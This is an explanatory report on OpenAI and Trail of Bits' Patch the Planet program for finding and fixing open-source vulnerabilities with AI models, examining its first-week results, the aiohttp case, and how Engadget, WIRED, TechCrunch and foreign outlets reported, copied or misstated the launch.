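# How the press received OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and what OpenAI stood to gain from it

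## What OpenAI launched in June 2026, and the reasons it gave

Patch the Planet is a program for finding and fixing security flaws in open-source software. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits announced it on June 22, 2026. OpenAI supplies AI models and pays for the researchers. Trail of Bits' engineers use the models to search a project's code and then write fixes, and the project's own developers decide which fixes to accept. The program belongs to Daybreak, a wider OpenAI cybersecurity effort that began in May 2026.

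OpenAI presented Patch the Planet as help for developers who could no longer keep up with AI-written bug reports. Some of the press saw it as a response to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had started its own security program in April. OpenAI also announced new security products on the same day, which raises the question of what the company stood to gain in customers and goodwill.

### Open-source projects and the flood of bug reports

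Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change. Much commercial software depends on it, because companies building apps usually take the parts that handle encryption or network traffic from open-source projects and write only the rest. One such part is curl, which transfers data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer, put the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026), a post on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Curl is installed in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment.

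A project's maintainers decide which changes go into it. Many are volunteers, and most projects have few of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), one of two posts the company published on June 22, cited research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used projects. In 94 percent of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 percent of the code added in a year.

An outsider who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can read, send back or accept ("merge"). An outsider who has found a bug but has no fix can open an issue, a note in the project's tracker that is normally public. A public note about a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can use, would alert attackers before anyone had fixed it. Security researchers therefore practice coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the project privately and publish only once there has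 been time for a fix. Someone at the project must triage the reports, sorting them into real, false and duplicate, and rating how serious the real ones are.

AI made this work harder in two different ways, and curl experienced both. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid for reports of real vulnerabilities, and it spent over $100,000 on 87 of them. When Stenberg announced the end of the bounty on his blog in January 2026, he explained that the share of submissions that were confirmed had fallen from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent from 2025. He blamed much of the fall on "AI slop", plausible reports that a language model had made up and that took a long time to debunk.

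Then, around March 2026, the reports became good. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. On May 14 it received 18 in 24 hours. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) compared this with two months' worth of reports two years earlier. For each report, the team had to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug had entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the researcher. Halfway through one release cycle they had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, a record for the project, although nobody had found one that curl rated as high severity since October 2023. Stenberg wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time, and that he might have to cut them.

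OpenAI's June posts focused on false positives, already an old complaint at curl, but the program also offered people who would write patches. Filtering out false reports does little by itself for maintainers with many valid ones, who need more people to fix the bugs. Stenberg had asked for something simpler, that companies relying on curl pay for more developers.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

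Anthropic launched a program for defenders before OpenAI did. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organizations and reported that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

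OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). On the launch page, *Frontier AI for cyber defenders*, OpenAI said it aimed to build security into software from the start, as well as find and patch holes afterwards. Daybreak includes Codex Security, which scans code, confirms flaws and drafts fixes, and tiered access to OpenAI's models. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders verified by OpenAI get a version that refuses fewer security requests, and a smaller group doing specialized work, such as authorized penetration testing, gets the still more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber.

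In its June 22 expansion, OpenAI updated Codex Security, released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved defenders, opened a partner program for security vendors, and started Patch the Planet. GPT-5.5-Cyber reproduced 85.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

Patch the Planet gives each project an engineer, whereas Glasswing gave its participants a model and credits to run it, and they searched for vulnerabilities themselves or with outside help.

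### How an engagement runs

Each engagement starts with engineers asking the maintainers what they need and how they prefer to work, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the second of the June 22 posts. Some projects may want help confirming reports, others want patches, and others want better automated checks on each new change. The maintainers of the programming language Go asked for bug reports and no patches, so Trail of Bits' public list of the first week's work (2026) includes 18 open issues for Go and no pull requests. A selected project gets one engineer for a full week and some free access to OpenAI's products, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*.

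The engineer then sets goals for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs GPT-5.5-Cyber and can work on a goal for a long time without further instructions. The teams relied on a few established methods that took much less work with the model.

In fuzzing, the best known of these, a program feeds huge numbers of malformed inputs to the software under test and watches for crashes. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes the showpiece of the first week, a setup for testing the compression library zlib. The engineers had asked the model for remotely exploitable bugs without telling it how to find them. The model fuzzed the library instead of reading its heavily reviewed source code, and wrote test programs for a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* estimated that the same work would have taken one of the firm's experts two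 to three weeks. OpenAI's post reported the firm's estimate as "at least several weeks", a slight exaggeration in OpenAI's favor.

In a second method, variant analysis, Codex reads the public record of a past vulnerability, extracts the pattern behind it and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Separate AI agents then try to reject each candidate as false or duplicate before a person sees it. In differential testing, the engineers run several implementations of one standard on the same inputs. If two produce different results, at least one may be wrong. Trail of Bits compared cryptographic libraries this way and found several problems in how they handle the certificates that identify websites.

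OpenAI emphasized the next step, human confirmation. It said Trail of Bits' engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the evidence, checked the finding against the project's own account of which attacks it tries to resist, removed duplicates and corrected the severity. Correcting the severity was a large job because, Trail of Bits found, models without guidance rate everything as critical. Written security documentation helped, and the firm called that of pyca, a group that maintains a Python cryptography library, "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives.

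For each confirmed flaw, the engineers write a patch and tests that will catch the flaw if it returns, in whatever form the maintainers prefer. They report the flaw through the project's usual channel, whether private or public. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how and when to publish the details.

Trail of Bits does most of this work. OpenAI wrote that the firm had committed its entire security research organization to the opening phase, and the firm described clearing the schedules of dozens of engineers. HackerOne runs a platform on which researchers report vulnerabilities, and its *Patch the Planet* describes the company's part as "the shared intake, triage, and tracking layer". OpenAI was less specific about the role of Calif, a security research company, saying only that HackerOne and Calif were helping with triage, disclosure and "additional focused vulnerability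 discovery efforts". Calif presumably does the extra searching, since its researchers had already used Codex to find and exploit flaws in the operating system FreeBSD.

### The first week in figures

Trail of Bits reported that in the first week its engineers worked on 19 projects, with over 30 having joined, and found "hundreds" of bugs. It counted 64 pull requests, 37 of which maintainers had merged, and 51 public issues, 19 of which were closed with a fix. Besides Go and pyca, the projects included curl, the Python language and its website, the package index PyPI, and Sigstore, which lets users check where software came from.

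The public numbers leave out much of the work because of coordinated disclosure. Several projects take security reports through HackerOne, private advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, or mailing lists, and most of those reports were still secret on June 22. At curl, for example, a report on HackerOne stays private until the team has dealt with it. Serious flaws in careful projects are therefore the least likely to appear in the public numbers. The secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check the figure of "hundreds" at launch. The two companies described that figure differently. Trail of Bits wrote of "discovered bugs", while OpenAI wrote of "security issues" in one post and "issues for review" in the other, and an issue awaiting review may turn out not to be a real flaw.

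The public can check the list behind the totals, and the totals do add up. The 64 pull requests and 51 issues do not represent 115 separate flaws, because a bug and its fix can each have an entry. In go-jose, a library for signed messages, one issue concerns code that strips whitespace before reading a message, and one merged pull request stops it from doing so. Some of the 37 merged pull requests were not security fixes. Ten went into RustCrypto's library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Most of those corrected wrong results, and at least one added a feature. Another seven went to python.org and the tools that publish new versions of Python, where the engineers also added an automatic security scan. Trail of Bits itself wrote that its best contributions were arguably "not even bug or security fixes".

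"We showed up with the patches: 37 are already merged," the firm wrote in its launch post. But its own list shows that maintainers wrote nine of the 37, eight of them for the aiohttp project, after Trail of Bits had reported the flaws. The visiting engineers wrote the other 28, which is still a lot for a short visit.

### aiohttp, from report to release

aiohttp is a Python library for sending and answering web requests. Trail of Bits privately reported a cluster of ten issues to its maintainers, who are mostly volunteers. Eight of the ten received CVE numbers, the identifiers under which the security industry catalogs known vulnerabilities, according to aio-libs, the group that maintains the library.

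One of the eight flaws involved a login method in which a program proves that it knows a password by sending a scrambled value computed from it. If a site redirected an aiohttp program to a second site that asked for a login, aiohttp would respond with a value computed from the first site's password. An attacker who controlled the second site could collect that value. According to *CVE-2026-54276* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, the attacker would probably need a weakness in the first site to cause the redirect, and could recover the password only if the cryptography was weak or the user had reused the password. OSV lists the severity as medium, 6.3 out of 10. Another flaw could send a cookie meant for a single web address to that site's subdomains as well, after a program had saved the cookie to disk and reloaded it. Several others let an attacker exhaust a server's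 memory.

According to Trail of Bits, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, seven of them inside one five-hour window. The maintainers, aio-libs, say the fixes were written, reviewed and merged "a couple of days later". Both accounts can be true if Trail of Bits counted from the start of the repair work and the maintainers counted from the report. The aiohttp *Changelog* (2026) credits seven of the eight fixes to the same maintainer.

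The fixed version came out on June 7. Two days later Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026060921* (2026), a public bulletin, described all eight flaws and told users to update. Coordinated disclosure calls for this order, with the fix available before the description circulates. Engineers had finished with these flaws two weeks before OpenAI announced the program, and Trail of Bits last updated its list on the morning of June 22. Some of the 37 merges in the first-week figures may therefore have come after the five-day sprint that OpenAI described.

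aiohttp is the best-documented case from the launch and in some ways an odd one to stand for the program. Trail of Bits found and confirmed the flaws there, but the maintainers did the patching, which was the part OpenAI had promised to take off their hands. aiohttp was also better prepared than most projects. It had been through a professional audit in 2025, had joined a GitHub security program in April 2026 that came with $10,000, and had begun writing down which attacks it defends against. A project with one tired maintainer and no such preparation would be a harder test.

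### The reasons OpenAI and Trail of Bits gave

OpenAI publicly committed to human review of findings, finished patches and later technical reports, and anyone can check whether it delivered them. Its posts are weak evidence of why it acted, because it wrote them for maintainers, customers and officials whose good opinion it wanted. It would have had cause to give the same public-spirited reasons whether it was motivated by them, by rivalry with Anthropic or by a plan to sell more software.

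The main reason OpenAI gave was that finding flaws no longer protects anyone unless somebody fixes them. Finding serious vulnerabilities used to take scarce skill, but models now find them in bulk, faster than defenders can patch them. "The bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities," OpenAI wrote. Stenberg's account of his working days supports that diagnosis, and he had no stake in the program when he wrote it in May. Anthropic had used the same word on June 2, when it called verifying, disclosing and patching the bottleneck in cybersecurity and mentioned talks with third parties about doing more of that work for open-source software. The bottleneck is a reason for any AI company to run such a program, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI started one that month.

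OpenAI's second argument was that many systems depend on the same open-source software. A flaw in a popular networking library can affect thousands of systems built on it, while the few people who maintain the library have to fix it. "Open-source software is shared infrastructure. Securing it should be shared work," OpenAI wrote. Stenberg had asked for something similar from the companies that use curl, but he wanted lasting pay for his own team, while OpenAI offered visiting engineers and tools.

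The company also argued that strong defensive tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few". This is somewhat at odds with its decision to release GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had approved. OpenAI said that attackers could use the same abilities, so wide access had to come with checks on who was asking. Patch the Planet is one way around this restriction, since maintainers can benefit from the model's findings without having access to the model.

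Trail of Bits, which had worked with open-source projects for more than a decade, gave its reasons more bluntly. It wrote on its program page that maintainers could not keep pace now that anyone can use a leading model to file a bug report. Its founder and chief executive, Dan Guido, said in Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026), a paid promotional interview, that the engineers spent as much time on improving how projects design and build their software as on individual bugs. On July 2 Trail of Bits said the goal was to get ahead of "a firehose of bug reports" that highly capable models would soon create, by finding the bugs first. It named GPT-5.5-Cyber as an example of such a model. By that account, OpenAI was paying to soften a problem that models like its own were about to make worse. OpenAI's two posts came close to giving this reason but never stated it so plainly.

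## How Engadget, WIRED and the trade press reported the launch

Most of the reports from June 22 and 23 relied entirely on a few posts that OpenAI and Trail of Bits published on June 22. The main exception was WIRED's *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, which included interviews with Dan Guido of Trail of Bits and Fouad Matin, OpenAI's technical lead for cybersecurity. The other stories differ mainly in which part of the news they put first and how carefully they copied the figures.

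### The angles reporters chose

Sites for general technology readers mostly presented the program as relief for maintainers. In Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, Mariella Moon explained that security researchers would check the models' findings before maintainers saw them, help with the patches, and leave behind procedures that the projects could keep using. Manisha Priyadarshini's Digital Trends report, *The maker of ChatGPT wants to make open-source projects...*, presented the program the same way. She wrote that AI tools produce a flood of possible vulnerabilities that overworked people have to sort, a problem she called "real and specific."

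Techzine, a European site for IT professionals, was the most enthusiastic. Its article credited OpenAI with tackling the maintainers' complaint directly, and judged GPT-5.5-Cyber comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. Unlike the other main reports, it connected curl's participation in the program with Stenberg's position as one of the best-known critics of AI-written vulnerability reports, and it expected the coordinated approach to be a much-needed change for him. That expectation was based on his old complaint about worthless reports, but by May his team was struggling with good ones.

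Trade publications for security professionals focused instead on OpenAI's own main argument, that AI has made flaws easy to find, so the hard part is now fixing them. Most of them attributed this argument to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) presented it as something OpenAI was "arguing", and Ionut Arghire's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*, in SecurityWeek, did the same. Help Net Security put the idea in its headline, *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*. The Hacker News (2026) stated it as fact without attributing it to OpenAI.

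SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) had the most careful wording, describing "a shift in how OpenAI talks about AI and security". This leaves open whether OpenAI's work had also shifted, and the announcements gave mixed evidence. Patch the Planet paid people to write patches, but in the same post OpenAI also listed many discoveries, including five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, more than ten in Safari, and 24 working exploits that give an ordinary Linux user greater privileges.

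The scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.5-Cyber had even less to do with fixing vulnerabilities, since none of the three tests measures whether a patch works. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, ExploitGym tests whether it can turn them into working attacks, and SEC-bench Pro tests whether it can discover and demonstrate flaws. The model's largest gain over GPT-5.5 was on ExploitGym, where it scored 39.5 percent against 25.95 percent. OpenAI said it was still evaluating the model on "real remediation workflows", and Mascellino and Help Net Security both reported this. SecurityWeek went further than the published results by putting "Patching Over Discovery" in its headline.

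Other outlets framed the launch as a contest with Anthropic, which had withdrawn its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models earlier in June after the Trump administration put export controls on them. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) led with the new model, said Anthropic remained "in limbo", and gave Patch the Planet one bullet point. Neowin's headline, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, refers to CyberGym scores of 85.6 percent for OpenAI's model and 83.8 percent for Anthropic's. The Decoder also used that comparison in its headline and reached Patch the Planet only near the end. A 1.8-point lead in reproducing known flaws has little bearing on whether visiting engineers can help a volunteer project, so these stories are mainly about the model rather than the program.

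WIRED's full headline described OpenAI patching open-source bugs "as It Takes on Anthropic's Mythos", but more than half of the article was about maintainers and what the program offered them. SiliconANGLE called the timing "notable" because Anthropic's absence gave OpenAI room to press its case. Engadget was the most definite about rivalry. Moon wrote that OpenAI had launched Daybreak "in response to" Project Glasswing, without saying how she knew. OpenAI did not give this reason in its June posts, so the claim about its motive is Engadget's.

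Trail of Bits collected nine press headlines on its program page. Seven are from WIRED, Engadget, SiliconANGLE, Axios, SecurityWeek, Help Net Security and TechCrunch. PulseAugur, a news aggregator, credits the TechCrunch story to Lucas Ropek in its entry *OpenAI launches "Patch the Planet" to bolster open-source security*. It is unclear who published the other two, "Trail of Bits Teams Up with OpenAI in Major Open-Source Security Initiative" and "OpenAI rolls out AI-led push to fix open-source software flaws". Trail of Bits chose the headlines itself, but it included the stories about rivalry.

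| Outlet | Main angle | People interviewed | Added to the announcements | Judgment of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Relief for maintainers | None | Daybreak as a response to Glasswing | None |
| WIRED | Relief for maintainers; contest with Anthropic | Guido, Matin | Size of the sprint, use of the engineers' time, token subsidy | None |
| SiliconANGLE | From finding to fixing | None | Remark on the timing | None |
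| Infosecurity Magazine (Mascellino) | From finding to fixing | None | Note that OpenAI ran its own benchmark tests | None |
| Techzine | Relief for maintainers | None | Stenberg's record as a critic | Favorable |
| Digital Trends (Priyadarshini) | Relief for maintainers | None; paraphrases Guido and Matin | Little | Calls the problem real, gives no verdict on the remedy |
| Axios | New model; contest with Anthropic | None | Anthropic's dispute with the government | None |
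| SecurityWeek | From finding to fixing | None | Little | None |
| Help Net Security | From finding to fixing | None | Little | None |

### What Guido and Matin told WIRED

Guido told WIRED the program had two aims. One was to help open-source software "get ahead of AI bug-hunting tools", which matches what his firm wrote elsewhere. The other was to let the open-source community see the benefits of AI coding tools as well as the downsides. Neither company mentioned the second aim in its launch posts. It came from OpenAI's partner, not OpenAI, but it is relevant to what OpenAI stood to gain because OpenAI sells an AI coding tool.

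Guido also described how the engineers had spent their time, which the announcements had not. They spent about half of it looking for severe bugs that were easy to discover, presumably because attackers with similar models would find those first. They spent the other half adapting AI agents to each project's code, so that they could leave the agents with the maintainers and teach them how to use them. The estimate must be rough, since it leaves no time for writing patches. Still, a team with the newest models spent about half its time finding bugs, which complicates the claim that this has become the easy part. Trail of Bits, where Guido is chief executive, had used almost those words as a heading in its own post on the same day.

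Matin spoke mostly about costs. He said maintainers work out of love for open source and were now "stuck reviewing slop CVEs", meaning worthless reports of supposed vulnerabilities. He said OpenAI wanted to offset the cost of fixing software, "whether it's tokens or people power". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. Matin said OpenAI had subsidized 20 trillion tokens of Codex Security scanning since the product's preview began earlier in the year. That figure covers both private and open-source code, so it is not the budget of Patch the Planet. WIRED did not give the subsidy's value in dollars.

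The article's most useful detail was the size of the opening sprint, in which 25 Trail of Bits engineers, roughly a fifth of the firm's workforce, worked for five days. Averaged over the 19 projects, that is between six and seven days of one engineer's time for each. The "dozens" of engineers mentioned in Trail of Bits' launch post were therefore about two dozen. Guido said the firm would keep up its intense commitment over the long term, with OpenAI's funding and unmetered use of the models.

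In the remarks that WIRED quoted, neither man mentioned Anthropic. WIRED itself framed the launch as a contest in its headline, and pointed out that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The magazine may have planned that framing for some time. A Greek repost of the article, hashmag.gr's *Το OpenAI συνεχίζει τον μύθο του Anthropic*, uses WIRED's picture, whose file name begins with 061526 and contains what looks like an earlier headline, in which OpenAI "Hires an Army" and "Battles Mythos for Cyber AI Supremacy". A file name is weak evidence, but if the number is a date, WIRED was working on the story a week before the launch and the companies had briefed it in advance, which would be ordinary practice.

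WIRED's article on the launch also covered a warning issued the same day by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance expected AI to transform both cyberattack and cyberdefense within months. The warning was the article's only statement from people with no tie to either company, and it was about AI and cybersecurity in general.

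### Checking the reports against the announcements

Engadget understated the fixes. Moon reported 51 issues, 19 of which had "already been fixed", and both numbers match the Trail of Bits post. But she left out the 64 pull requests the firm had also counted, 37 of them merged, so a reader would conclude that the first week had produced only 19 fixes. Adding 19 and 37 could count some fixes twice. The 37 include eight aiohttp fixes that were presumably not among the 19, because the 51 issues were public and Trail of Bits had reported the aiohttp flaws privately.

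Her article also overstated the findings by calling the hundreds of bugs "legitimate", when one of OpenAI's posts had called them only "issues for review". Help Net Security more cautiously called them potential issues. A later report, Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security*, gives the same figures as Engadget, 51 and 19, but describes the 51 as notable security issues. They were probably the less serious ones, since the most serious flaws tend to be reported privately.

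Engadget, SiliconANGLE, Tech Edition and Priyadarshini all wrote that Trail of Bits had committed its entire research organization, but left out OpenAI's qualification that this was for "our initial surge". The omission makes a week of concentrated effort sound like a standing arrangement. It is less serious because Guido told WIRED he intended to stay heavily involved, though that is a weaker promise than keeping a whole department on the project. Priyadarshini also repeated WIRED's figure of a fifth of the workforce without explaining how it fits with "its entire research organization". Both can be true if the research organization makes up about a fifth of the firm.

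The worst-handled figure concerned Codex Security. OpenAI had written that since March human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that over 500,000 had "automatically been determined to be fixed". In the second case software looked at the code and concluded that the problem was gone, so the larger number depends on the tool's own judgment. Reporters treated it in four different ways:

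- SiliconANGLE gave only the 70,000 that people had marked, which is the safest choice.
- Help Net Security gave the 500,000 and kept OpenAI's wording about automatic determination.
- Mascellino wrote that the company had "over 500,000 findings logged as fixed", with no mention of how it had counted them.
- SecurityWeek wrote that 500,000 findings had been "resolved automatically", which changes the meaning. A tool that checks whether a flaw has gone is much less impressive than one that removed it.

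OpenAI shares the blame for this, because a graphic in its post shows "500K+ Fixed findings" without any qualification.

OpenAI's wording may also have misled Help Net Security, which wrote that OpenAI's security researchers check vulnerabilities and patches with the maintainers. In the opening week, Trail of Bits' engineers did this, but OpenAI had called them "our security researchers". The difference matters to a project deciding whether to take part, because it would be letting in people from an independent firm that OpenAI pays, not OpenAI's own staff.

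The most misleading error came from a smaller site. Open Source For You's *OpenAI Launches Project To Fix Open-Source Security Bugs* said the models "automatically write, test, and merge" security fixes, but the program leaves merging to people. OpenAI had written that maintainers "remain in control" of which patches go into use, and 27 of the first week's 64 pull requests were still unmerged when Trail of Bits published the figures. A maintainer who believed the article would have good reason to refuse the offer, because automatic merging would give an outside company control over the project's code. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Patch the Planet to Help Secure Open Source Software* made a less serious mistake by attributing the phrase "code EMTs" (emergency medical technicians) to the program, though neither OpenAI nor Trail of Bits used it in their launch posts.

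WIRED was mostly accurate but made two small errors. It compared GPT-5.5-Cyber's CyberGym score with that of an earlier version of the same model, whereas OpenAI had compared it with the general-purpose GPT-5.5. It also said that participants get six months of Codex Security, when both companies had described that access as conditional. Axios called CyberGym an internal benchmark. OpenAI had not, and the label is probably wrong because Anthropic's model has a score on the same test. Mascellino correctly reported that the figures came from OpenAI's own testing, which is a reason for caution about the scores regardless of who designed the test.

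Techzine praised OpenAI for responding to maintainers' complaint but misdescribed the complaint. It wrote that maintainers were drowning in useless AI-generated "fixes", but Stenberg and OpenAI had described a flood of reports. Bad reports and bad fixes take up maintainers' time in different ways, and Patch the Planet responds to the bad reports by sending more fixes, after people have checked them. The article also said OpenAI claimed that fuzzing can be done within a day. OpenAI had said that the setup for fuzzing can be built in that time, after which the fuzzing still has to run.

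### Who was independent of the two companies

These reporters interviewed nobody who was independent of OpenAI. Matin works for the company, and it was funding the work Guido's firm did on the program. Guido could describe what his engineers did better than anyone outside the firm, and his estimate of how they divided their time has some value because it was not especially flattering to the models. But he was a poor judge of whether maintainers were better off. Priyadarshini repeated remarks by both men from WIRED without naming the magazine, so a reader of both articles might think the men had been interviewed twice.

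The maintainers of the 19 projects from the first week were best placed to judge the program. WIRED, Engadget, SiliconANGLE, Techzine, Digital Trends and Infosecurity Magazine quoted none of them, and included no comment from Anthropic or from a security researcher outside the program. Reporting was limited on launch day because many of the flaws were still private, but reporters could still have asked a maintainer whether the bug reports were correct, how much work the patches needed, or whether the engineer's visit had taken more time than it saved.

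Trail of Bits had also published its list of issues and pull requests. A reporter could have learned from it in an hour that maintainers wrote nine of the 37 merged changes themselves. None of the six outlets reported this, although it bears directly on the firm's claim to have shown up with the patches. SiliconANGLE did cite outside research, by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, on how few people maintain popular projects, but it took the finding from OpenAI's post. The research supports the need for help but did not test the kind of help Patch the Planet offers.

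Most reporters had little information and sensibly gave no verdict. Techzine gave a favorable one, based on the announcement and the example of curl. Curl's founder had written in detail that spring about what his team needed, but Techzine did not quote him on whether Patch the Planet provided it. Two days after the launch, Begeek's *OpenAI veut “patcher la planète” du logiciel libre* (2026) called the move useful and "pas anodin" (not innocuous).

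## TechCrunch's report and BeGeek's "useful, and not innocuous"

On the day of the launch, Lucas Ropek of TechCrunch, an American technology news site, called Patch the Planet something open source badly needs, but he also read it as a "competitive swipe at Anthropic". He thought it was unclear how the program would last or grow. Writers in several countries seem to have reused his report, *OpenAI launches new initiative to help find and patch open source bugs*, within two days.

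Ropek explained the program's name as a play on "Hack the Planet", the slogan of the 1995 film *Hackers*. To show why flaws in open-source software matter, he cited log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. A severe flaw in it, made public in 2021, endangered companies across the industry. He also mentioned the fear that tools like Anthropic's Mythos can automatically find existing bugs and write exploits (working attacks) for them. In his view, OpenAI was doing the opposite by using AI to help open-source developers protect themselves.

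This contrast, which makes the launch look like a swipe, is weaker than it sounds, because both companies had models capable of attack and were giving them to people who defend software. Anthropic was already providing Mythos to defenders through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had shown in its launch post that its models could write exploits too.

Ropek's doubt about the program's future was reasonable on June 22. Neither OpenAI's launch post nor Trail of Bits' gave a budget, an end date or the number of engineers who would stay on after the opening surge, though OpenAI had promised that more projects would join "in future rounds" and Trail of Bits reported a growing waitlist. The program did continue. In October, OpenAI described two months of work under it on critical flaws in the programming language PHP.

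### What "pas anodin" means

Jordan Servan's article for Begeek, a French site about technology and pop culture, came out on the morning of June 24. The summary line under its headline ends "Un move utile, et pas anodin", with "move" borrowed from English.

"Not innocuous" is a possible but misleading translation of "pas anodin". "Anodin" can mean harmless, but people use it at least as often to mean trivial, so "pas anodin" is usually an understatement for "not insignificant". A French speaker might say it of a choice of words or a change of job without suggesting that anyone will get hurt. In English, calling an offer of help "not innocuous" hints that the help may do damage. The translation makes Servan sound suspicious of the program, when he was only telling readers that there was more to it than help.

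The rest of the article supports the milder meaning. Servan explained the idea, without repeating the phrase, under his last subheading, "Un vrai besoin, mais aussi un signal envoyé au marché" (a real need, but also a signal sent to the market). He wrote that OpenAI was helping open source while aiming "une petite pique concurrentielle" (a small competitive dig) at Anthropic. He alleged no harm to anyone, such as OpenAI seeking control of the projects' code or its tools making maintainers dependent on the company. He thought the plan clever "on paper" and said it clearly met a need.

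Some people will have seen "pas anodin" in a link preview and never read this explanation, because Begeek also supplies the summary line to search engines and social networks as the article's description.

Servan never said which market he meant. It could be customers, investors or rival companies, and the only recipient he named was Anthropic. His subheading raises the possibility of a commercial motive, but the article offers no evidence for one. He did not mention that OpenAI had announced security products on the same day, or that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and either fact would have supported that suggestion.

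### The two articles side by side

Servan cited no other news outlet, but all of Ropek's main points are in his article:

- **The film.** Both writers traced the program's name to *Hackers*.
- **log4j.** Both used it as their example of a flaw in open-source software that spread trouble through the industry. Servan moved it to the top of his article, before he introduced the program.
- **Mythos and exploits.** Both described the fear that AI will find bugs and then help to write attacks.
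- **The formula.** Ropek had OpenAI turning it around, and Servan wrote that OpenAI "retourne la formule", which is the same image.
- **Duration and scale.** Both found it unclear how the program would work in the long run or how it could expand. Servan put this near the end.
- **Anthropic.** Ropek's "competitive swipe" corresponds to Servan's small competitive dig, and both men paired it with the remark that open source needs the help.

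Servan did not get these points from the launch posts, since neither OpenAI's post on Patch the Planet nor Trail of Bits' announcement mentions the film, log4j, Mythos or Anthropic. He could have thought of some of them himself, because anyone who knows the film would recognize the slogan, log4j is a stock example, and Mythos had been in the news since April. He is much less likely to have chosen the same set by chance, including the image of the formula.

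His passing remarks are better evidence, because a writer has less reason to arrive at them independently. Servan observed that open source is decentralized and unevenly supervised, and that automated cybercrime is not new but could become much simpler. Both remarks also appear in Dmytro Sizov's *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that was almost certainly a translation of Ropek's. Its picture loads from TechCrunch's server, and in the first sentence Sizov writes that OpenAI is helping the open-source community "improve its game" in cybersecurity, translating an English idiom word for word.

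Servan also left out the first week's results, which both launch posts reported. He wrote that the engineers "doivent examiner" (are to examine) possible problems, as if the work had not yet started. A reader of Begeek would have known that the program's future was uncertain, but not that it had produced anything.

All this suggests, but doesn't prove, that Servan worked from TechCrunch's report. He may have used another article that had borrowed from Ropek, since at least one such article was already a day old. Besides translating, he reordered the material, toned down the swipe and added a few phrases of his own. Only one of these, the "signal to the market", bears on motive.

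### The same report in other countries

The Chinese technology site IT Home published its story before Servan and Sizov did. The portal Sina (新浪网) carried IT Home's version, *OpenAI推出“修补地球”计划，用AI助力开源社区提升网络安全* (2026), at 9:06 a.m. on June 23 in Beijing, which was still the evening of June 22 in California. Like Sizov, IT Home covered all of Ropek's points and credited no other outlet. It introduced a quotation from OpenAI's announcement with the words "IT Home noticed", which implies that its own staff had read the announcement.

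Windows Report was more open about its source and ended its article "Via TechCrunch". That credit helps explain why it attributed the phrase "code EMTs" to the program. The comparison was very probably Ropek's joke, since Sizov and IT Home also likened the engineers to emergency medics for code. Windows Report also told readers that OpenAI was working on a social network and that one of its coding tools had been writing too much data to disk, neither of which is relevant to open-source security.

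In Russia, Alexander Antipov made a similar mistake with worse consequences in *OpenAI*, a report for the security site SecurityLab (Antipov, 2026). He wrote that "the source" gives log4j as an example and that "the material" separately mentions Mythos, but he never named this source, and for the launch he linked only to OpenAI's announcement. A Russian reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had brought up its rival's model when presenting its own program, which would be a good reason to think the launch was aimed at Anthropic, but the announcement did not mention Mythos. Antipov also promised in his summary line that programmers would finally stop being distracted by false alarms, which went well beyond the first week's results.

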